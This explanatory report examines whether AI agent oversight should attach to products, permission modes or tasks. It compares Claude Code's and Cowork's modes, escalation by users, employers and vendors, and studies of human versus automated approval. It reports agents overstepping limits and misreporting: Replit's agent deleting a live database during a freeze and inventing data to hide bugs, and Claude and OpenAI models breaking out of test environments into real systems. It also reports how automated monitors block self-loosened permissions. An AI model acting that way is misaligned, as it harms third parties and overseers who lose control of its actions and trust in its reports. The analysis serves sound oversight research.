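# Should AI risk oversight attach to the product, the mode or the task?

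## What are the product, the mode and the task, and why does the choice matter?

An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with a person approving some or none of the steps. A chatbot can tell its user what is wrong with a spreadsheet, while an agent can open the spreadsheet, correct it and email it to the accounts department. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. Even the leading developers differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and chooses its own tools.

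Many AI agents have a setting for how much they may do without human approval. The same agent can wait for approval at every step in one session and work unsupervised in the next. Anyone who writes rules for it, whether a legislature or the developer's safety team, has to decide whether the rules attach to the product, the mode it runs in or the task it performs.

Oversight can attach to the product, the mode or the task. The *product* is the AI system as its provider supplies it, including all its modes. A *mode* is a setting that fixes how much the system may do before it needs approval from a person or an automated check. A *task* is a piece of work a user gives the system, such as ranking job applicants. Tasks are made up of *actions*, which are single steps that read or change something, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

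The product, the mode and the task can all be seen in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists three modes. In Manual mode the agent pauses for approval, in Auto mode an automated check reviews most actions instead, and in Skip mode the agent works without either safeguard. Users can switch modes at any time from a menu in the chat box. Some limits apply in every mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the company's browser agent may never make purchases or create accounts, and must always ask before it enters sensitive information into a website.

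Some rules use a fourth object, the *model* underlying the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. The proposal followed a screening of 896 academic papers and a review of more than 80 regulatory and policy documents. Where the line between model and system falls can decide who is to blame. In China's AlienChat case, a court convicted an app's developers over obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because other parts of the app had led the model to produce the material.

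Modes are part of the product because the permission menu is software built around the model, and the same model can be used with many different menus. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of the 30 prominent agents they documented run on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). A rule attached only to the model therefore applies to many products at once and does not distinguish between their modes.

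### Classification, evaluation and duty

A rule can attach a classification, an evaluation or a duty to a product, a mode or a task. A classification puts the unit in a category, such as "high-risk". An evaluation tests how it behaves. A duty is something a particular person or company must do. One choice of unit does not settle all three, though people debating AI oversight often argue as if it did.

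The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, treats human involvement differently when classifying a system and when setting duties for its use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change what the system is for. But Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that an organisation using a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it.

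Evaluations often cover the underlying model rather than the product built on it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety reports for only four of the 30 products they studied. So a single hiring tool may be classified by its purpose, its published test results may describe only the model, and the duties may fall on two companies that had no part in the testing.

Such a split can be deliberate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a first filter. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Heim and Koessler argue that such a threshold should pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and that closer evaluation should then inform which safeguards the developer owes. A rough measure that is easy to apply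 can be good enough for classifying models and still be a bad basis for deciding what anyone must do.

### Five levels of autonomy

Vendors choose their own names for modes, so comparing them requires a common scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that autonomy can vary on its own, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

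| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it, keeps part of the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user on direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
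| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, for instance without a password, or needs sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency stop. |

Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

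*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil have put a similar idea into practice. They grade each agent twice on their own five-point scales, once for what it can do and once for what it may do. One agent finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, traces the cause and can start a repair job. Its capability grade is four, but the company runs it at a permission grade of three, with a person approving consequential actions, because an ill-judged repair job can corrupt other data. The company could also run it at two, purely as an adviser, without assessing its capability again. A second agent helps engineers who face some 20,000 field reports a year. It could do more, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can take back a wrongly sized part once it is down the well. These two deployments show that a large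 organisation can use this separation in practice, but they are thin evidence that it works everywhere.

Usage data support this. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents and found that the longest stretches its coding agent Claude Code worked without stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

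Autonomy and capability are not fully separate, though. Capability limits how much autonomy makes sense, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an autonomy level also depends on capability. Testers first run the agent without a user, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. A weak agent built to run alone would fail the first round and be rated below level 5, even though its design only lets the user stop it. A rule about modes should therefore record what the product permits and treat how well it performs as a separate finding.

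A single product can also have several levels. The AI Agent Index puts ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" function within the same product at levels 3 to 5. It puts HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while someone is designing an agent and at level 5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers.

### One assistant, nine combinations

Our hypothetical example, similar to products on sale, is an office assistant that a company buys for its personnel department. In *ask* mode, it requests approval before every action. In *check* mode, an automated check approves or blocks each action. In Claude Code's version, the checker is a second AI model, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In *unattended* mode, the assistant acts without approval. Unattended mode belongs at or near level 5. Ask mode fits the scale badly because the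 assistant does the planning, as at the higher levels, but cannot act without approval.

The department has three tasks for it: putting CVs into a standard layout, ranking the applicants for a post, and sending rejection emails.

| | Ask | Check | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reformat CVs** | A person approves each edit. Mistakes are small and easy to reverse. | The check may pass an edit that drops a line from a CV. | A whole folder can change before anyone looks. Kept originals limit the damage. |
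| **Rank applicants** | A person approves opening the files and saving a list, without necessarily questioning the order of names. | The check has little to object to: reading CVs and saving a list are harmless actions. | The list reaches the recruiter and nobody has watched the assistant make it. |
| **Send rejections** | A person sees each email before it goes. | A polite, well-formed email to the wrong applicant may pass. | Wrong emails can go out by the hundred, and nobody can recall them. |

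Ranking carries risk in every mode, unlike reformatting, which carries little in any. The harm in ranking lies in the order of the names, and approving the agent's actions does not test that order. The automated check in Cowork, for example, looks for problems such as data leaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads), and an unfair shortlist is neither. European regulators seem to share this view of ranking. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that under the draft guidelines a recruitment tool still counts as high-risk when a person makes the final decision, if its output materially influences who gets the job. Of the three tasks, only sending has a risk that depends mostly on the mode.

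Suppose a regulator concludes from this that four of the nine combinations need strict duties: ranking in every mode, and sending rejections unattended. It could compare possible rules using two terms from Schuett (2019), *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do.

A product rule treats the assistant as a single case. If the regulator imposes strict duties on it, they needlessly cover five combinations, including reformatting CVs when a person approves every edit. If the regulator exempts it, the rule misses all four combinations that worried the regulator. A mode rule distinguishes three cases. If it targets unattended mode, it needlessly covers unattended reformatting and misses ranking in ask mode and check mode. A task rule also distinguishes three cases. If it targets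 only ranking, it covers nothing needlessly but misses unattended sending. If it also targets sending, it misses nothing but burdens the department that reads every email before it is sent.

The task rule does best on this count, but the result depends on the four choices behind it. Someone who worries mainly about agents destroying files or running out of control would add unattended reformatting to the list, and a rule on unattended mode would then cover only cases that need oversight. I suspect much of the disagreement over whether oversight should attach to the product, the mode or the task is about which harms matter: unfair decisions about people, or damage done before anyone can step in.

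A rule could name task and mode together and fit the four combinations exactly. But there would be nine cases to police, and a real assistant accepts any task its user types in, so the list of cases could never be complete. Rules on actions partly avoid this problem. Cowork users can set a tool that sends email to "Always ask". A person would then have to approve every rejection, and no one would need to identify the task. This setting wouldn't help with ranking, because ranking and reformatting both consist of opening files, reading them and writing a file.

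The table also leaves out what the assistant can reach. Dartmouth's guidance to its staff and students, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, traces the agent's risks to what it can see and what it is allowed to do. Unattended reformatting is riskier when the agent has access to every personnel file than when it has access to one folder of copies, even though the task and mode are the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) bases its main criticism of the EU AI Act on this point: an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and they can grow after sale in ways that have little to do with its stated purpose.

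### Criteria for judging a unit

The unit of oversight should fit the risk and be practical for a regulator to use. Heim and Koessler defend training compute on four grounds that can also be used to judge other units. Compute tracks risk, if imperfectly, and developers can estimate it before training begins. It is hard to game, because cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a less capable model. Outsiders, such as the firms that supply the computing power, can check it without learning trade secrets. For agents, a fifth criterion is needed, which is that the unit should identify a party who can answer for it.

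The product does well on most of these criteria but worst on tracking risk. Its name and provider are known on the day of sale, and an inspector can buy a copy.

A regulator can tell from the mode how much can happen before a person looks, but only if the person does look. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and say that an agent that needs one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. A company could therefore satisfy a mode rule on paper while its staff click through the approval screen. An outsider can see from the product which modes exist, but needs logs held by the vendor or the customer to find out which one was running at a given time.

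The task is closest to the harm but hardest to know in advance, because the assistant's provider cannot list what customers will ask for. The wording of a request is also an unreliable guide to the task. For example, a recruiter who types "put the CVs that best match the advert at the top" has asked for a ranking without using the word.

Even a unit that passes these tests today may fail them later. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. A Californian bill from the same year relied on training compute and would almost certainly not have covered it. They also expect companies to exploit unclear rules for counting compute to stay just under a threshold.

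Responsibility is the hardest criterion to apply to agents because many parties shape what an agent does. One company trains the model, another builds the assistant and its automated check, and the customer chooses the mode and sets the task. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". Makers of the outside tools that agents use often fall outside the EU AI Act's main categories. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the difficulty by attaching the rules for the most advanced AI to large developers, identified for instance by their yearly spending on research. This would make it clear who is responsible for each duty. But a rule based on the developer cannot distinguish between reformatting a CV and ranking the person it describes. The California and New York laws that take this approach also leave out smaller companies, whose agents may be just as capable.

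## Who or what changes a product's mode?

Anyone who enforces a rule on modes has to know which mode an agent is in, and the mode can change in the middle of a task. *Mode escalation* is any move to greater autonomy. The user, the user's employer, the vendor or the agent itself can cause it, as can a change in the agent's surroundings. Sometimes the mode shown on the screen stays the same even though the agent has become more autonomous.

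### Modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic gives it six modes, which differ in what it may do without asking first.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in its project folder. It asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. |
| Accept edits | Also create, change, move and delete files in its project folder. |
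| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan. It normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. |
| Auto | Most things, but a second AI model reviews the riskier actions and can block them. |
| Don't ask | Only harmless actions and those the user approved in advance. Claude Code refuses the rest. |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no review. |

Across the six modes, less supervision does not always mean that the agent can do more. In Don't ask mode, nobody supervises the agent as it works, yet it can do less than in Manual mode, where the user might approve any action. An autonomy level alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. Mode names can also mislead. Manual mode is still called "default" in Claude Code's settings files, although new sessions normally start in Auto mode.

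In Auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without review. The checking model reviews nearly every other action before it runs. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Bypass mode doesn't use the checking model. It still asks the user before running a few extreme commands, such as deleting the user's home directory, but users can switch off that prompt too.

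Users switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and a bar on the screen displays the current mode. Switching to Auto mode needs no confirmation. When the agent asks permission to run a command, one answer is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a single click can approve the command and end manual approval for the rest of the session. Approving a plan also changes the mode, from Plan mode to either Auto mode or manual approval, depending on the user's answer. Bypass mode is harder to reach. Users have to enable it when they start the program, and the first time, a warning requires them to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Later sessions skip the warning.

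Administrators can narrow these choices for a whole organisation through *managed settings*, which override the settings on each user's machine. They can pick the starting mode, remove Auto or Bypass from the menu, and forbid particular actions in every mode, including Bypass. If an administrator disables Auto mode while someone is using it, the session leaves Auto when the new setting arrives. Users can still choose among the remaining modes.

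Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, that compared these modes with Claude Code's Auto and Bypass modes. The firm tested the versions available in mid-July. By early August OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic warned that this could change the results.

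### Users

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted around 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

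Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. In its account, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder work that needs more correction. Claude Code started in Manual mode at the time, so some people may have been changing a setting they had never wanted. The study also covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

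Either way, the mode is an unreliable guide to *actual oversight*, meaning the checking that takes place. A user in Bypass mode may still be watching the agent closely. For this reason, Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its data are less reassuring about complex tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to make these estimates and considers them upper limits.

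By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in Bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used Bypass or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). These figures can't be compared with February's to show a trend, because the earlier study measured automatic approval according to users' experience, while this one counts how sessions begin. Anthropic published the figures in an announcement arguing for making Auto mode the default, and they support that argument.

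The "don't ask again" answers loosen supervision without changing the mode. About half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% whose rule allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules had much the same effect in practice. A session with such a rule still displays "manual mode on". Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the commands they would have let through go to the checking model. Switching from Manual to Auto mode therefore increases checking for some users.

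A standing rule also rests on the assumption that someone who has approved a command many times will want to approve it next time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that their permission decisions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers advise designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

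The task is a weak predictor of how much autonomy a user will grant. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how independently their coding agents worked in 11 kinds of activity, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work) (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. More developers gave agents high autonomy for testing (53%) than for planning (34%), but 12% supervised testing closely and 13% let the agent work independently on planning.

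The study does not show that tasks are irrelevant. About 70% of the variation remained unexplained, and some of that may come from individuals who trust an agent with one activity and not another. All 11 activities were also parts of software development, so they probably differ less from one another than reformatting CVs differs from ranking applicants. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which the autonomy people would accept varied by task and was lower where the developer was responsible for the outcome.

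Developers who gave the agent more autonomy also tended to approve its actions with less scrutiny when it did ask, so the remaining prompts did not make up for the missing ones. Wu and colleagues first tried to measure autonomy with Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but people in the pilot found the roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with the simpler scale. A regulator who asked companies to report autonomy levels could expect similar trouble.

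### Organisations

An employer can change the mode for hundreds of people at once. Garner Health used managed settings to make Auto mode the starting mode for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic presents this as a way for Garner Health to standardise software development, since the company no longer needs to maintain lists of approved commands by hand. Nuro, another customer, runs agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning.

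Whether such a change counts as escalation depends on what people were doing before. The software company Gusto adopted Auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks altogether. The new mode reduced human review for engineers who had been reading every prompt, but it added a check for those who had been working in Bypass mode. The check has blocked at least one action in about one in ten Gusto sessions since mid-May, though this figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

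Setting a starting mode also gives an administrator limited control, because employees can switch to another mode with a keystroke unless the administrator removes the other modes. An auditor who looked only at the company's settings could tell which mode sessions start in, but not which modes employees use later.

Organisations can use the same controls to limit autonomy. Claude Code has a special configuration for customers who handle American medical records under the privacy law HIPAA. Anthropic sets their sessions to start in Manual mode by default, though Auto and Bypass remain available. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restricted what their agents could access, and 50% said they required extra human review of high-risk changes.

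### Vendors

A vendor can give its product more autonomy without the user changing a setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the mode at launch as a research preview that developers had to switch on. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans started in Auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Large organisations kept their old default for the time being, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

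Anthropic justified the switch with tests in which Auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did. On 22 October it went further, announcing that Auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, and that administrators at large organisations would get an email before the change applied to them. The published safety data covered only Claude Code. Coding is unusual because developers can test the result and often undo a bad change, so the data is weaker support for using Auto mode in an agent that sends email or fills in forms.

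By late November, recent versions of Claude Code started in Auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic. A notice of this appears once, at the top of a user's first such session in the terminal. Users who had set a different starting mode kept it, although on some plans they get a one-time prompt to choose whether to change it. Anthropic can also turn Auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in Manual mode.

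A vendor can also change what a mode permits without changing its name. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the mode was new, describes default rules that blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the shared version of the code that other people build on. By November the default rules allowed this in the repository where the agent was working. Other rules had become stricter, especially on sending confidential material outside the organisation, and a newer AI model was checking the agent's actions. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run if the checking model blocked actions too often. Now it stops the blocked action but lets the agent keep working.

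Someone who tested Auto mode in the spring would therefore have tested something quite different from what customers were using in the autumn. A rule that named "Auto mode" would have applied to both versions. To avoid this, regulators would have to define a mode by which actions the agent can take, who or what reviews them, and what happens when a reviewer rejects one.

### The agent itself

Agents sometimes exceed the limits their users believe are in place. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build apps by describing them. The agent deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. TechTarget,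 drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that he was already complaining on 17 July that the agent invented data and reports to cover up bugs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, dates the deletion to 18 July.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. SaaStr later recovered the data, and its account of the lessons calls for controls that an agent cannot bypass. Tessl reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to what he called the "code freeze" pain by promising "a planning/chat-only mode". Lemkin had believed the agent was in a mode that the product did not yet have. SaaStr's account and Masad's promise both suggest that the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and that nothing in the software enforced it.

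Replit (2025) announced a plan mode on 5 September, alongside a build mode for carrying out the work. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes plan mode as a way to discuss and plan an app without changing its code or data. Once a customer has published an app, Replit also keeps its live database separate from the one used in development, so later development work does not directly alter live records, even when the agent is in build mode.

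Some modes still depend partly on the model following instructions. Claude Code's Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In the terminal, however, it does not enforce this block if the user started the session with Bypass mode available. The agent still has instructions to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts will go through without a permission prompt. Limits that users state in conversation can also be lost. In Auto mode, a user can type "don't push" and the checking model will block attempts to send code elsewhere. But that model relies on rereading the conversation each time, so the limit may disappear when a long session is shortened to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a formal rule.

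An agent can overstep even when no freeze is in place and it is trying to help. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than people wanted. One user asked an agent to cancel a job on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another case, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeager attempts to help. In each, the user had given the agent enough technical access for the action but had not meant to authorise it.

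Auto mode includes some protection against an agent loosening its own supervision. The checking model blocks Claude Code from using its own controls to change its permissions and from launching another agent with approvals turned off. Agents can also reduce their own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

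### Surroundings

During 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In these tests, a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the setting was a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, left the connection open without either company noticing at the time.

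The consequences reached several outside organisations. Anthropic described four incidents in its fuller assessment in September, each involving a different model. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

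No one had changed a mode. Each model ran unattended, as planned, for about 10 to 34 hours of active work on the task its testers had set. Unattended work seemed acceptable because the testers believed the models could not reach anything real. They were wrong, so the same mode carried a risk nobody had agreed to.

Anthropic has changed its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had wrong information about where they were. By September it thought that explanation too generous. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning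 and recklessness as well as the open connection. The later account has better evidence behind it, because the first relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

A separate incident supports the later account. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Sealing off the environment would have prevented the four earlier incidents, but a model can also take unauthorised actions in an environment set up exactly as its operators intended.

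In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone checking the environment beforehand could have found Anthropic's mistake, which left a way out already open, but would have had to discover the software flaw to prevent OpenAI's breakout.

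Ordinary users depend on similar assumptions. Anthropic recommends Bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as those without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the rest of the computer. If that isolation fails, the mode offers no other protection. Smaller changes can matter too. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but if a colleague makes the repository public, the same action in the same mode publishes the company's code. Auto mode now checks whether the destination is public before approving such an action. Anthropic ran this kind of check on its three main test incidents and found that it would have blocked two.

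### Which changes would each kind of rule bring to light?

Suppose a product rule requires the vendor to register the product and report new versions, a mode rule requires the customer to record the mode of every session, and a task rule requires the customer to record what work the agent receives. The table applies all three rules to one example of each route.

| What happened | Product rule | Mode rule | Task rule |
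|---|---|---|---|
| A user leaves Manual for Bypass mode | No. Bypass was always part of the product. | Yes. A broad standing approval, however, would still go down as Manual. | No. The work is the same. |
| An employer sets a new starting mode | No. The vendor has changed nothing. | Yes. | No. |
| A vendor changes the default | Yes, if the report has to cover default settings. | Yes. If the vendor changes what a mode permits but not its name, no. | No. |
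| Replit's agent deletes data during a freeze | No. The product is the same. | No. No setting changed. | No, unless someone compares the agent's actions with its instructions. |
| A sealed test turns out to be online | No. | No. | No. The models were doing the task they had received. |

The task rule does badly here partly because the comparison is unfair to it. Mode escalation is a change in autonomy, which a record of tasks would not be expected to show. A task rule may not need to detect it. If ranking job applicants carries the same duties in every mode, the personnel department's duties don't change with the switch, and the regulator has no reason to track it. Detecting a change of mode matters when a rule is less strict because a person is supposed to be approving the agent's actions. Lawmakers who adopt such a rule also need a way to find out when that supervision stops.

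Oversight of cases like the Replit deletion and the test incidents would need a record of what the agent did and what it could reach. A block on actions such as deleting live data could also have stopped Replit's agent, whatever its mode. However, only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Records also help only if someone examines them. Anthropic had transcripts of its security tests but did not search them for intrusions until OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. Anthropic's first search covered some 141,000 test runs and missed a break-in from January, which the company found only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator.

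## Is a supervised mode safer than an autonomous one?

Lighter rules for supervised modes are based on the assumption that supervisors stop harmful actions. When Anthropic tested this in 2026, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated check stopped almost nine in ten. Anthropic sells the check, and university researchers have found it far less reliable on other tasks. The evidence is still strong enough that a regulator should not assume a supervised mode is safer, though it does not show that autonomous modes are safe.

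### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of Auto mode's checking model.

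The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed only 6 that they rejected. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

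If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, they would have stopped 943 between them. Adding the tester would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. One reason the gain is so small is that testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed.

The small gain also assumes that either the tester or the check can stop a command. If testers could have overruled the check and had given the same answers, only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13.0%, would have stayed blocked. A legal requirement for "a human in the loop" could leave the catch rate almost unchanged or cut it to about a seventh, depending on whether the human can overrule the check.

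The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what was normal. Developers might protect their own code better. The experiment included only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones the testers or the check would have blocked. Anthropic was also testing its own product. These problems could easily change the size of the 75-percentage-point gap, but they would have to be very large to reverse it.

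Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It does not claim that the check is better than a careful expert.

### When a person has the last word

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that telling people a check has flagged an action may not be enough, though it might make them look more carefully than the testers did. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

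People in one group decided whether to approve every action. For another group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but people in this group stopped 54% of them, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. The model's referrals did not improve protection because the person still made the final decision.

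A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They stopped only about 40% of the overreach. That was significantly less than the group that decided on everything stopped, but the difference from the group with the AI model was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

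Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 went ahead because a person approved them when asked. We cannot tell from Yan's design why these people approved more than the others. They felt as much in control as the other groups, so asking users whether they feel in control would be a poor test of a supervised mode.

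The simulation involved no real money or data, and some of the overreach was mild. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Even so, the results are a warning for any law that relies on users to set their own limits, because a user can set a limit for every kind of action and still have decided almost nothing in advance.

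### Why people approve harmful actions

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not fall. This pattern fits *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them the fastest. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

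The content of the approval prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways the request did not reveal. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data.

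Volunteers who saw only a short description, as in a conventional approval prompt, approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate was 43% among those who also saw the exact details of the action, and 33% among those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well. A fourth group saw the same information as the third, arranged to show what the action would bring about, and approved 24%, though the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The extra information increased the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and people also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A rule based on modes would count all four screens as "ask before acting", even though people approved more than twice as many forbidden requests with the first screen as with the fourth.

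The studies give very different pictures of how well people supervise agents.

| Study | Harmful or overreaching requests per person | Share people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
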